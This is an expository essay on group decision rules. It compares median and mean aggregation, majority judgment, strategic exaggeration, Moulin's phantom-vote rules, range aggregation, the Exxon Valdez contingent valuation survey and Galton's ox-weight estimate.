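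In a poll of 737 voters before the French presidential election of 2012, for example, 56.7% graded François Hollande Good or better and about 55% graded him Good or worse, so his median grade was Good (Laraki 2022, *Electoral reform*). The centrist François Bayrou also had a median of Good. To break such a tie, the method counts the voters who graded each candidate above the median and those who graded each below it, and the largest of these four groups decides. The largest group was the 45.05% who graded Hollande above Good, so he came first. Bayrou came second, though he was only fifth when voters could name just one candidate.

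About 400,000 people took part in a French left-wing primary that used the method in January 2022, and the British Academy uses it to elect new fellows.

Laraki argues that grades let people express more than a single vote can. The second round of the 2017 French presidential election drew 5.5 million fewer valid votes than the first, and many of the missing voters rejected both candidates. With grades, they could have rated one Poor and the other Inadequate. Adding or removing a candidate also leaves the others' grades unchanged, as long as voters judge each candidate on their own merits. Unlike an average, the median does not require anyone to decide how many points "Good" is worth.

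Majority judgment doesn't always choose the median position, despite its name and its use of medians. Suppose the nine members of the skewed committee grade every possible budget by how close it is to their ideal point. A budget's median grade is then the grade from its fifth-closest member. For a budget of 20, that member is 10 away. A budget of 15 is within 5 of six members, so it gets a higher median grade and wins, even though five of the nine members prefer 20.

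Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, explains this pattern. In effect, the method finds the half of the voters who are easiest to satisfy together and picks the option that is best for the least satisfied member of that half. In Laslier's example, 49% of people are spread evenly over the left half of a line from 0 to 1, and 51% over the right half. The median voter is at about 0.51, but majority judgment chooses 0.75, the middle of the right-wing camp. Balinski replies that real elections are nothing like points on a line, and that it is good for democracy if candidates away from the exact centre can win. That may be a good reason to use majority judgment in elections, but anyone who defends the method this way can no longer claim that Black's theorem supports the result.

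The most serious objection applies even when there are only two options. In this nine-member version of an example from Laslier, a committee grades two plans out of 20.

| | Four members | Four members | One member | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Plan B | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Plan B wins even though eight of the nine members prefer plan A by wide margins. Laslier shows that the same can happen with 101 voters, 100 of whom prefer the loser.

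Now suppose two more members join. Both like the two plans but slightly prefer B, so they give B 20 and A 19. With eleven members, the median is the sixth grade, which is now 19 for plan A and 11 for plan B, so A wins. If the two newcomers had stayed at home, B would have won. Theorists call this a participation failure, or the no-show paradox.

In reply to the first problem, Balinski says the majority did get its way on the question members were asked, since five of the nine think A deserves no more than 9 and five think B deserves at least 10. Laraki adds that majority votes between pairs of candidates have an embarrassing flaw too, because the candidate with worse grades can win. Suppose 40% of voters grade one candidate Excellent, 36% Acceptable and 24% Inadequate, while a rival gets 36%, 34% and 30%. The first candidate has the better set of grades, but 60% of the same voters may prefer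 the rival.

This is a difficulty for majority voting, but the comparison doesn't help plan B. If we put each plan's nine grades in order from best to worst, A is ahead in eight places and B only in the fifth, which is the median and therefore decides the result. A committee that has to carry out one of the two plans would have trouble explaining the choice of B to eight of its members.

Laraki points out that every method which always elects the Condorcet winner can also fail participation. Balinski also argues that both examples are too artificial to matter. They depend on a gap in the grades exactly at the middle, such as the one between 9 and 20 for plan A. Balinski reports that no such gap has appeared in any trial with a hundred or more voters.

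The 2012 poll supports this, even for a candidate as divisive as Marine Le Pen. Almost 48% of voters gave her the lowest grade, Inadequate, and 46% gave her Fair or better. Her median was Poor, which only 6% chose. If another 3% of voters had moved down to Inadequate, her median would have fallen, but only by one step. Large electorates seem to have a few voters at every grade, which prevents the median's worst jumps. A committee of nine split into two camps may have nobody at the grades in between.

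## The mean: counting how far apart people are

Unlike the median, the mean depends on how far apart the members are. If the four members at 90 in the two-camp committee moved to 50, the mean would fall from 45.6 to 27.8, while the median would stay at 10.

The median minimises the total distance to the members' ideal points. The mean minimises the total of the squared distances:

Q(*x*) = (*x* − p₁)² + (*x* − p₂)² + … + (*x* − p₉)²

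To prove this, call the mean *m* and split each distance into two parts, *x* − p = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − p). Squaring the right-hand side gives (*x* − *m*)², (*m* − p)² and a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − p). When we add up all nine members, the cross terms cancel, because the amounts by which some members lie above the mean add up to the same total as the amounts by which others lie below it. This leaves

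Q(*x*) = Q(*m*) + 9(*x* − *m*)²

The first part does not depend on *x*. The second is zero at the mean and positive everywhere else, so the total is smallest at the mean.

| Committee | Total squared distance at the median | Total squared distance at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Skewed | 11,650 | 10,050 |
| Two camps | 25,600 | 14,222 |

We can picture each member pulling the budget toward the amount they prefer. Under the median, everyone pulls equally hard, so the camp of five prevails over the camp of four. If members instead pull harder the further they are from the budget, it settles at the mean, where the pulls balance. On the two-camp committee, this happens when the five members are each 35.6 away and the four are each 44.4 away.

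### How fast does harm grow?

Choosing between the mean and the median partly depends on how a member's loss grows with the distance between their position and the collective one. The mean minimizes total loss, and so maximizes total welfare, if each member's loss grows with the square of that distance, while the median does so if loss grows in proportion to it.

For a member who wants 90, a cut from 90 to 80 is as bad as a cut from 20 to 10 if losses are proportional to distance. If losses are squared, the second cut is fifteen times as bad, because it adds 1,500 to the squared distance and the first adds 100. Squared losses seem plausible for a department that can absorb a small cut by postponing some purchases but would have to dismiss staff after a large one. Proportional losses fit a budget that buys identical items, each as useful as the last.

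There are many possibilities in between. Suppose loss grows as distance raised to some power. The budget with the smallest total loss for the two-camp committee is then as follows.

| Power | Best budget |
|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 10 |
| 1.1 | 17.8 |
| 1.5 | 41.2 |
| 2 (squared) | 45.6 |
| 3 | 47.8 |

As the power increases, the best budget moves closer to 50, halfway between the camps. Someone who thinks that doubling a gap makes it even moderately more than twice as bad should therefore prefer a budget near the mean for this committee, even if they don't think gaps should be squared exactly.

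Singh (2014), in *Linear and quadratic utility loss functions in voting behavior research*, compared the two assumptions using data from 20 countries and found that proportional losses predict votes better than squared losses do. This counts somewhat in the median's favour, but the evidence is about elections, not budgets. A voter's choice among parties also reflects only that voter's own preferences, so we can't use it to determine whether a gap of 80 is as bad for one person as for another.

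Both welfare arguments add up different people's losses, so both need an answer to that question. If each of the four high members has twice as much at stake as each low member, we should count their losses double. The best budget then rises from 45.6 to 59.2 with squared losses, and from 10 to 90 with proportional losses. Anyone who follows Arrow in rejecting comparisons between people's losses has to reject both arguments. Black's theorem would still support the median, since it doesn't rely on welfare, but the mean would need a new defence that doesn't rely on it either.

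### Which differences cancel out?

In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) list conditions, known as axioms, that a fair rule might satisfy, and show that only the mean satisfies them.

One axiom is unanimity. If all nine members want 30, the budget must be 30. The median satisfies this axiom too, as does almost any sensible rule.

The other, "cancellation of opposite changes", requires the result to stay the same if two members change their minds by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose that on the evenly spread committee the member at 50 moves to 45 and the member at 90 moves to 95. The mean is still 50, but the median falls to 45.

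The mean is the only rule that satisfies all these axioms. On the evenly spread committee, if the members at 10 and 90 both move to 50, they move 40 each in opposite directions, so by the cancellation axiom the result doesn't change. The same is true for the pairs at 20 and 80, 30 and 70, and 40 and 60. After these moves all nine members want 50, so by unanimity the result is 50, and it must also have been 50 before the moves.

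On a lopsided committee, we pick one member below the mean and one above it, and move both towards it by equal amounts until one of them reaches it. On the skewed committee, for example, a member at 10 can go up by 23.3 to the mean of 33.3 while the member at 100 comes down to 76.7. Repeating this puts at least one more member at the mean each time. The sum of the figures never changes, so the mean stays the same and the last member must end up there too.

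The median has its own cancellation axiom, which Renault and Trannoy credit to Ching. "Cancellation of extreme preferences" requires the result to stay the same when two members join, one at each end of the scale. If members who want 0 and 100 join the skewed committee, its median stays at 20, but its mean rises from 33.3 to 36.4.

No rule that respects unanimity can satisfy both cancellation axioms. Suppose a committee's only member wants a budget of 20, so the budget is 20. If two more members join, wanting 0 and 100, the budget must stay at 20 by Ching's axiom. But equal and opposite moves can turn 0, 20 and 100 into 0, 40 and 80, and then into 40, 40 and 40, where the budget must be 40 by unanimity. By the other axiom, these moves don't change the budget, so it must also be 40 when the members want 0, 20 and 100.

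The two axioms differ on whether distance should count. Ching's newcomers cancel whenever one is below the result and the other above it, even if one is 20 away and the other 80, as on the skewed committee. The other axiom makes sense only if we can compare the sizes of two moves.

Neither axiom is obviously right. Suppose one member of each camp on the two-camp committee switches to supporting 50. They move equal amounts in opposite directions, so the mean remains 45.6. The median rises from 10 to 50 because the low camp has lost its majority. It seems reasonable to say that the two changes offset each other, but also that the collective position has changed because the committee now has two moderates and no majority camp.

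The axioms also don't account for how strongly members feel. Renault and Trannoy point out that a rule satisfying cancellation of opposite changes can depend only on the members' ideal points.

Some groups want to give members different weights, for example because each represents a different number of people. Renault and Trannoy extend their result to this case using an axiom they illustrate with the United States Senate. If each senator's weight equals the share of the population he or she represents, and all the people represented agree with their senator, then replacing the senators with a direct vote of the whole population should not change the result. With this axiom, and a technical one that rules out sudden jumps when weights change slightly, the only possible rule is the weighted mean.

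### What was an oil spill worth?

The gap between the mean and the median came to billions of dollars in a survey about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The state of Alaska sued Exxon, partly over the loss to Americans who might never visit the Sound but cared about it. No market sets a price on that loss, so the state paid for a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe a public project and ask people whether they would pay for it.

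*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey. Interviewers visited a national sample of households and spent about 20 minutes explaining the spill and a plan to prevent a similar one over the next ten years by having ships escort every tanker through the Sound. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Those who said yes were then asked about a higher price, and everyone else about a lower one. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120.

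Households didn't have to name a maximum, so the researchers estimated the spread of maximum payments by fitting a curve to the answers. The median household would pay $30.30, and the mean was $97.18. Allowing for a group of households that would pay nothing lowered the mean to $79.20. The lowest mean consistent with the answers, found by assuming that every household's maximum was at the bottom of its possible range, was $53.60, still far above the median.

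| Figure used | Per household | Total for 90.8 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30.30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lowest possible mean | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
| Mean, allowing for households that would pay nothing | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

The team gave Alaska the lowest of these totals. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues explained in their original report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), that they could estimate the median reliably but not the mean. They had tried four standard curves. The mean was $66.78 with one and $220.43 with another, while a third had no finite mean. The medians were much closer together, and three of the four were around $30.

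The highest price in the survey was $250, and roughly one household in ten would have paid more. Nobody knew how much more, so the mean depended mainly on the shape of the chosen curve above $250. Finding the median only required knowing that these households were in the upper half.

This is a good reason to report the median, but it doesn't make the median the right quantity. Multiplying the mean by the number of households gives the total they would pay, whereas multiplying the median by it gives the revenue from the highest equal tax that half of them would vote for. Carson and colleagues knew this and presented their $2.8 billion as a lower bound. In theory, they wrote, the correct measure was the mean amount people would accept as compensation for the damage, which is higher still.

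According to Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, Alaska shared the results with Exxon, which settled before any court had to choose between the figures. The company paid $1 billion in damages, on top of about $2 billion it had spent responding to the spill and restoring the area.

### Cost-benefit analysis and referendums

If the escort ships had cost $50 per household, the plan would have lost a referendum, because more than half of households would not have paid that much. It would still have passed a cost-benefit analysis, because even the lowest possible mean, $53.60, is more than $50.

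Cost-benefit analysis calls for the mean because it compares total benefits with total costs. The usual justification is the Kaldor–Hicks principle, under which a project is worthwhile if its winners could compensate its losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay that compensation, so a household that would pay only $5 for the ships still gets a bill for $50, even if a richer household could have covered the difference. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, note that critics have attacked the principle severely on ethical grounds and that it can lead to logical inconsistencies.

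A referendum corresponds to the median because a plan passes if its price is below what the middle household would pay. A stricter voting rule corresponds to a lower point in the distribution. If the escort ship plan had needed a two-thirds majority, the highest price that could pass would have been about $12, judging by the fitted curve. Carson and Hanemann call the choice between these measures "essentially a value judgment" and add that different situations may call for different measures. Politicians tend to ask what a majority would approve, but the law on environmental damage is meant to restore everyone who was harmed to their original position, which favours a mean.

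Osborne and Turner (2010) compare the two methods in *Cost Benefit Analyses versus Referenda*. In their model, cost-benefit analysis leads to higher welfare when benefits are private, meaning that a policy is worth different amounts to different people. A referendum does better when the policy is worth the same to everyone and people differ only in what they know about it. Caring about a distant coastline looks more like the private case, although respondents who doubted that the escort ships would work were disagreeing about a fact.

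### Whose money counts?

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they care. Suppose a surgeon would pay £200 to save a park and a porter would pay £20, and that these amounts would be equal sacrifices for them. The surgeon's £200 then adds ten times as much to the mean as the porter's £20, even though the surgeon cares no more about the park.

In the Exxon Valdez survey, respondents with higher incomes were willing to pay more. In a test in the original report, capping each household's willingness to pay at 2% of its income lowered the mean by 25% but the median by only a few cents. Part of the drop in the mean reflects the guesswork about the top of the curve, but it still shows how much of the mean came from very large payments that no one had been asked about.

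In *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, Medin, Nyborg and Bateman explain that adding up willingness to pay without weights measures welfare only if an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. Using data from seven surveys, they instead assumed that the public good was worth the same to everyone and let the value of money vary. This changed the estimated totals dramatically. They also note that there is no generally accepted way to check which assumption is closer to the truth.

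The median also has this problem, since the middle household's answer depends on what it can afford. But if the richest households doubled their offers, the median would stay the same as long as those offers were already above it. People who want to count strength of feeling without counting wealth could also keep the mean and give richer people's money less weight, though someone would have to set the weights.

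### Stray figures and equal steps

Galton's complaint about cranks still applies, but it is less worrying on a scale that stops at 100, because one committee member can move the mean by at most 11.1. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate, which is a separate problem from honest extreme views.

For small changes, the mean is steadier than the median. If one member's figure changes by a pound, the mean changes by 11 pence, while the median can change by a whole pound if that member is the middle one. Renault and Trannoy mention a proof by Holzman that singles out the mean using a requirement of this kind, that small errors in the data should not affect the result too much. So which rule is more robust depends on whether we expect many small errors or a few huge ones.

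A common compromise is to drop the highest and lowest figures before averaging. On the skewed committee, dropping one figure from each end lowers the mean from 33.3 to 27.1, and dropping two lowers it to 18. This works well if the high figures were typing errors. If they were real preferences, the committee has excluded the two members who wanted a bigger project. On the two-camp committee, the same procedure gives means of 44.3 and 42. It makes little difference there because the disagreement doesn't come from a few stray figures.

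The mean also needs a scale on which every step represents the same difference. This is a serious objection to averaging verbal grades, and it causes further trouble with rankings. The objection is weaker for money, because amounts in pounds can be added regardless of how people value them.

Suppose the treasurer divides the 100 thousand pounds equally among the nine members and lets each split their share between the project and other work. If they all follow their ideal points, each low member gives the project about 1.1 thousand pounds and each high member gives it 10 thousand. The project receives 45.6 thousand, which is the mean. This method relies only on the principle that each member controls an equal share of the money. Nobody has to compare feelings or decide whether two steps are equal.

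Some governments do something similar with taxes. Renault and Trannoy report that taxpayers in Spain can choose whether up to 0.5% of their income tax goes to the Catholic Church or to NGOs. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, households choose which of two public school systems receives their property tax. The result is a mean of the taxpayers' choices, weighted by how much tax each pays, so richer people have more say, as they do with willingness to pay.

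### A result nobody asked for

If preferences are single-peaked, each camp in the two-camp committee prefers 45.6 to the other camp's figure. The objection people usually raise first, that no member wanted 45.6, is therefore weak on its own.

The objection is much stronger when harm levels off with distance. For example, a budget well short of 90 may already ruin the project for the high members, so that cutting it further makes little difference to them. If loss grows with the square root of distance, the total loss is 35.8 at a budget of 10, 44.7 at 90 and 56.5 at the mean. The mean is then worse than giving either camp everything it wants. The half-built bridge is an extreme case. Before averaging, a committee should ask whether a partly funded project is of any use.

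The mean gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. If all nine members of a committee want 10, each one who switches to 90 raises the mean by about 8.9. The median stays at 10 until the fifth member switches, then jumps to 90. In a large group with a mean of 50, the median can be anywhere from 0 to 100, so majority rule may give one side everything it wants even when the average opinion is in the middle. Renault and Trannoy conclude that averaging is better than majority voting for reaching a compromise in a very polarised society.

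The five low members may ask why they should give up so much for the other four. Their objection is reasonable if the committee sets many budgets and its majorities keep changing, because members who lose on one project will win on another. The four have a better case if they would otherwise lose every year.

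## When members exaggerate

The figures so far have been the members' true ideal points. But members choose what they report to the chair, and a member who knows the rule may get a result they prefer by reporting a false figure. A rule is strategyproof if no member can ever gain this way, whatever the others report.

The median is strategyproof as long as preferences are single-peaked. In the evenly spread committee, where the median is 50, the member who wants 70 gains nothing by claiming to want 100, because any report of 50 or more leaves the median unchanged. A report below 50 moves the median further from 70. Reporting 45 lowers it to 45, and reporting 20 lowers it to 40. The same argument applies in reverse to members who want less than 50, and the member who wants 50 already gets it. The argument holds whatever figures the other eight members report, honest or not.

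Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) note in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* that if no individual can manipulate a rule, no group can manipulate it to the benefit of all its members either. This holds when members judge results by distance from their own positions on a single scale.

The protection can fail if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the committee is deciding about the bridge again, and four members truly want 10, one wants 50 and four want 90. A budget of 50, the median, would cover about half of a new bridge. A member who wants 90, but would rather patch the old bridge than build half of a new one, can report 10 and bring the median down to 10.

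A strategyproof rule also does not guarantee honesty. The member who wants 70 neither gains nor loses by claiming 100. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) mention an extreme case in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. If all nine members reported 100 for whatever reason, the median would be 100, and no single member could change it.

When a group uses the mean, a member can often bring the result closer to what they want by lying. On the skewed committee, the mean is 33.3 if everyone reports honestly, which is too high for the member who wants 25. The other eight figures add up to 275, so this member can lower the mean to 30.6 by reporting 0. In general, a member who wants *p* should report 9*p* minus the sum of the other figures, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. If this member had wanted 31, reporting 4 would have made the mean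 exactly 31.

### Phantom votes

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed how to construct the strategyproof rules other than the ordinary median. We add fixed figures, known as phantom votes, to the members' reports and take the median of the combined set. Because the phantom votes stay the same whatever the members report, the argument that the ordinary median is strategyproof applies to these rules too.

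Renault and Trannoy give Moulin's theorem for rules that use only the members' ideal points, treat all members alike and are efficient, meaning that the chosen budget can't be changed to benefit one member without hurting another. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it always chooses the median of the *n* ideal points and *n* − 1 phantom votes, so a committee of nine has eight phantoms to place.

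| Where the eight phantoms are | What the rule does | Skewed | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0, four at 100 | Ordinary median | 20 | 10 |
| All at 0 | Lowest figure | 10 | 10 |
| All at 100 | Highest figure | 100 | 90 |
| All at 50 | 50, unless all members are on one side of it | 50 | 50 |
| 11.1, 22.2, 33.3 and so on up to 88.9 | A compromise that depends on the size of each side | 25 | 44.4 |

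The companies that ran Iran's oil industry from 1954 used a rule of this type. Each voted for a level of annual output, and they adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. On a committee of nine equal members, this rule would select the third-lowest vote, the same result as putting six phantoms at 0 and two at 100.

The nine members outnumber the theorem's eight phantoms, so the result always stays between the members' lowest and highest ideal points. If we no longer require efficiency, there can be ten phantoms, and putting all ten at 30 fixes the budget at 30 whatever the members want. If the rule may also treat members differently, the family of possible rules is larger still and includes letting the chair decide.

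The most important condition is that members have single-peaked preferences on one scale. If members can rank three or more options in any order, a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships. Budgets with several items create other difficulties.

### When everyone exaggerates

If one member of the skewed committee lowers a figure to 0, the others may change theirs too. We can see where this ends by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports where no member can do better by changing only their own. Renault and Trannoy show that averaging always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same budget. At equilibrium, no group of members can all benefit by changing their reports together.

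Any member who wants more than this budget, *y*, must already be reporting 100, because otherwise they could raise their figure and bring the budget closer to what they want. For the same reason, any member who wants less must be reporting 0. Only someone who wants exactly *y* can be reporting a figure in between.

If *k* members want more than *y* and the rest want less, the budget is *k* × 100/9, which is one of the evenly spaced phantoms in the last row of the table. It has 9 − *k* members and *k* − 1 phantoms below it, and *k* members and 8 − *k* phantoms above it. That makes eight figures on each side, so *y* is the median of the members' true ideal points and the phantoms.

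In the other case, *y* is one member's ideal point and lies between two phantoms. If *k* members want more, the other 8 − *k* want less. Then *k* phantoms lie below *y* and 8 − *k* lie above it, so *y* again has eight figures on each side.

On the skewed committee, six members report 0 and two report 100. The member who wants 25 can then get exactly that by honestly reporting 25, since (200 + 25)/9 = 25. The budget is lower than the honest mean because the two high members, at 90 and 100, can add only 10 in total to their figures, while the six lowest members can take off a total of 85.

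On the two-camp committee, five members report 0 and four report 100, so the budget is 44.4. The low camp's exaggeration lowers the total by 50 and the high camp's raises it by 40, so the two nearly cancel out.

| Committee | Honest mean | Mean when everyone exaggerates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Skewed | 33.3 | 25 | 20 |
| Two camps, at 10 and 90 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 10 |
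| Two camps, at 10 and 50 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 10 |

In the last row, the high camp wants only 50 instead of 90, which lowers the honest mean. But those four members will still report 100 as long as the budget is below 50, so with exaggeration the budget stays at 44.4. When members exaggerate, the budget depends mostly on how many of them want more than it and how many want less.

A committee that likes this outcome can get it without the exaggeration by announcing the eight evenly spaced phantoms, asking members for their true figures, and taking the median of all seventeen numbers. Aziz and colleagues call this the Uniform Phantom mechanism. They prove that it is the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity and is proportional, meaning that if every member wants either 0 or 100, the budget is the mean. The hardest part of the proof is showing that such a rule must treat all members alike,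 which makes it a phantom median. Proportionality then determines the phantoms' positions. If *k* members want 100 and the others want 0, the median is the *k*-th phantom, so that phantom must be at the mean, *k* × 100/9.

The Uniform Phantom mechanism also guarantees each group of like-minded members a limit on how far the budget can be from their ideal point, and the limit is tighter for larger groups. If four of the nine members share an ideal point, the budget is at most five ninths of the scale, or 55.6, away from it. The ordinary median leaves the four high members of the two-camp committee 80 away. Aziz and colleagues show that many rules besides the mean lead to the same budget once members exaggerate. Any rule does so if it gives this guarantee, has no sudden jumps, and raises the budget whenever someone raises their figure.

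### How far the result can move

Renault and Trannoy calculate how far exaggeration can move the result in a large group. On a scale from 0 to 1, let μ be the honest mean and *y* the equilibrium result. Then

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ *y* ≤ √μ

The proof uses a curve that shows, for each point on the scale, the share of members who want more than that. The curve falls from left to right, and the area under it equals the honest mean, μ. Its height at *y* is also *y*, because that is the share of members reporting 1. To the left of *y*, the curve is at least that high, so the area is at least *y*² and *y* is at most √μ. The curve is also at most 1 to the left of *y* and at most *y* to the right, so the area is at most *y* + *y*(1 − *y*), which rearranges to give the lower bound in the formula.

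If the honest mean is 0.5, exaggeration can move the result by at most about 0.2, so it must lie between 0.29 and 0.71. The median, as we saw, could be anywhere on the scale. The result reaches the upper limit if about 71% of members want 0.71 and the rest want 0, because the first group can all report 1 while the rest have no room to exaggerate.

Averaging does better in this comparison only when the honest mean is fairly central. Renault and Trannoy find that the possible results of averaging lie strictly inside the range of possible medians if the honest mean is between a quarter and three quarters. With an honest mean of 0.1, the median can't exceed 0.2, but averaging can give anything from 0.05 to 0.32, so exaggeration could more than triple the result.

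Even with a central mean, averaging may do worse than the median in a particular group. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, 60% of members are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% all want 0.4. The mean of their true preferences is 0.28 and the median is about 0.33, but exaggeration raises the average to 0.4.

### Do people actually exaggerate?

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the mean of their votes. The experimenters had assigned each participant's preferences, so they could compare each vote with what the voter was supposed to want. In an earlier version of the work, *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior* (2005), Marchese and Montefiori also considered what voters knew and compared the mean with the median.

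Renault and Trannoy report that participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and that the outcome seemed to lie between the honest and the fully strategic one. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as consistent with extreme voting when the best strategy is easy to work out. Both descriptions could be right if people exaggerated in the predicted direction but often stopped short of the end of the scale.

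In a laboratory experiment, Puppe and Rollmann asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. Some groups used the mean, and others used the median for each project, scaled so that the amounts added up to the budget. Participants knew everyone's preferences in one part of the experiment and only their own in the other, and the order varied.

Under the mean, participants mostly voted for extremes when they could easily see that this was their best strategy, and did so less often when it was harder to see. Under the median, members in the middle position mostly reported honestly, while the others often misreported in ways that did not hurt them. Scaling the medians creates some opportunities to gain by lying, but no participant managed to exploit them.

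The median also produced significantly higher total welfare, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen preferences for which the most obvious equilibrium was the same under both rules. This suggests that welfare depends on members' mistakes as well as their strategy. A miscalculation always moves the mean, but many miscalculations leave the median unchanged.

People seem to exaggerate less outside the laboratory. In *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology divide real money between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, using either the mean or the median. They found much less strategic behaviour than laboratory experiments had suggested. They had also expected the mean to attract more voters, because every vote moves it, but the difference in turnout was not statistically significant. The students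 may not have cared enough to work out a strategic vote, while a department head whose staff depend on the budget has more reason to do so.

Taxes that let payers choose who receives the money provide some evidence with larger sums. In France, firms pay a training tax of 0.5% of payroll and decide how to divide their payment among schools and training programmes. The tax raised €2 billion in 2011. According to Renault and Trannoy, it supplied 22% of the budget of ESSEC, a leading business school. Firms may support as many institutions as they like, but most, especially small firms, choose only one.

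This is what the theory predicts, since giving everything to one school is equivalent to voting 0 or 100. But it is weak evidence of strategy, because a small firm may want to avoid paperwork or may sincerely want to support only the school it recruits from. Spain, Italy and Portugal limit how much of their tax people can direct in this way. Renault and Trannoy suggest such limits as a remedy for exaggeration, because the limits reduce how far anyone can pull the result.

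### Ranges instead of single figures

Sometimes it is more natural for members to report a range. Climate scientists might estimate a range of likely warming, a panel of judges might set a sentence of five to ten years, and an AI developer might ask evaluators how far left or right a model's answers may lean. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, the legal scholar Alan Miller (2026) studies how to combine such ranges.

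Suppose three members would accept budgets of 10 to 60, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. If they voted on each budget separately, a majority would accept 25 and 45 but reject 35. The median rule for ranges avoids this gap. It takes the median of the lower ends, 20, and the median of the upper ends, 50, so the collective range is 20 to 50.

To define exaggeration, Miller assumes that each member has an ideal range and likes other ranges less as either end moves away from its ideal position. He proves that under any strategyproof rule, the lower end of the result can depend only on the reported lower ends, and the upper end only on the reported upper ends. Moulin's theorem then applies to each end, so a strategyproof rule that also treats members alike must be a median with phantom ranges.

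Miller also requires that if all members raise both ends of their ranges by 10, the collective range moves up by 10. The only rules left are those that rank the members' lower ends and upper ends separately and pick a fixed place in each ranking, such as the second-lowest lower end and the third-highest upper end. Averaging the ends also meets the new requirement, but it is not strategyproof.

When members report single figures, a committee can choose among many strategyproof and efficient rules, including the one with evenly spaced phantoms. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, proves that if an odd number of members report ranges instead, the ordinary median is the only strategyproof and efficient rule that treats them all alike. If the number is even, no such rule exists.

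Evenly spaced phantoms no longer work because their result can be inefficient. Suppose five members want a range that starts and ends at 0, and four want one that starts and ends at 100. The phantoms would give a range that starts and ends at 44.4. But if the five care mainly about where the range starts and the four about where it ends, all nine would prefer a range of 0 to 100.

Ranges also make it easier for members to gain by working together. Suppose three members want 0 to 60, 30 to 100 and 20 to 70, so the median range is 20 to 70. If the first cares mostly about the lower end and the second mostly about the upper end, they can both report 0 to 100, which makes that the collective range and leaves both happier. Yu shows that the only strategyproof rules that prevent such deals either fix one end in advance or depend on a single member, who can choose only within limits.

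### How much this counts against the mean

Exaggeration is a weak objection to averaging on the original two-camp committee. It moves the budget by only 1.1 and adds about 11 to the total squared distance, whereas switching to the median would add more than 11,000. Anyone who preferred the mean here because they consider large gaps especially harmful has little reason to switch to the median.

The objection is much stronger if the camps are at 10 and 50. The total squared distance is then 3,556 at the honest mean, 6,056 when everyone exaggerates and 6,400 at the median, so exaggeration removes most of the mean's advantage over the median. The committee can't avoid this by changing its voting procedure. As Renault and Trannoy point out, no procedure has the honest mean as its equilibrium result for every possible set of preferences.

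Exaggeration is also more worrying if only some members do it. With camps at 10 and 50, the budget is 50 if only the high camp exaggerates and 22.2 if only the low camp does. A rule that rewards whoever understands it best is hard to defend to members who gave their true figures. The chair could explain to everyone how to exaggerate, but it would be simpler to use evenly spaced phantoms and ask for true figures.

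All of this assumes that the scale has fixed ends. Galton's jurors could name any sum, so two jurors who disagreed about damages could keep outbidding each other, and there would be no equilibrium. Such a group should set a maximum before averaging, or use the median.

The field experiment gives some reason to think that a plain average will work well enough for nine colleagues who trust one another. If they start to exaggerate, the committee also loses its record of what people wanted. The chair will have five reports of 0 and four of 100, whether the high camp wanted 90 or only 50, and anyone who reads the minutes will think the committee is more divided than it is.

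## Estimating a fact is a different task

Members exaggerate because they want different budgets. If they were estimating the cost of a repair instead, they would all want an accurate figure, and they could later compare the median or the mean with the builder's bill. There is no comparable way to check what a divided committee should have wanted. Dietrich and List therefore restrict the question of whether a rule tracks the truth to cases where there is a fact independent of anyone's judgment.

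### Galton's ox

In the most famous crowd estimate, visitors to a cattle show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards with the guesses, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports that the median guess was within 1% of the true weight, which Galton thought creditable to "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment".

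A reader named Hooker wrote to *Nature* wishing that Galton had also given the mean. Hooker estimated it from Galton's summary table at about 1,196 lb, which was closer to the true weight than the median. Galton replied that the mean of all the guesses was 1,197 lb, but did not comment on how close this was to the true weight.

The estimate was even closer than either of them knew. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found two errors of one pound each.

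| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean guess | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| True weight | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |

Galton miscopied the weight in a draft, so its figures did not add up. The published version fixed the arithmetic by changing the median, which had been right. With the correct figures, the median was 11 lb too high and the mean was exactly right.

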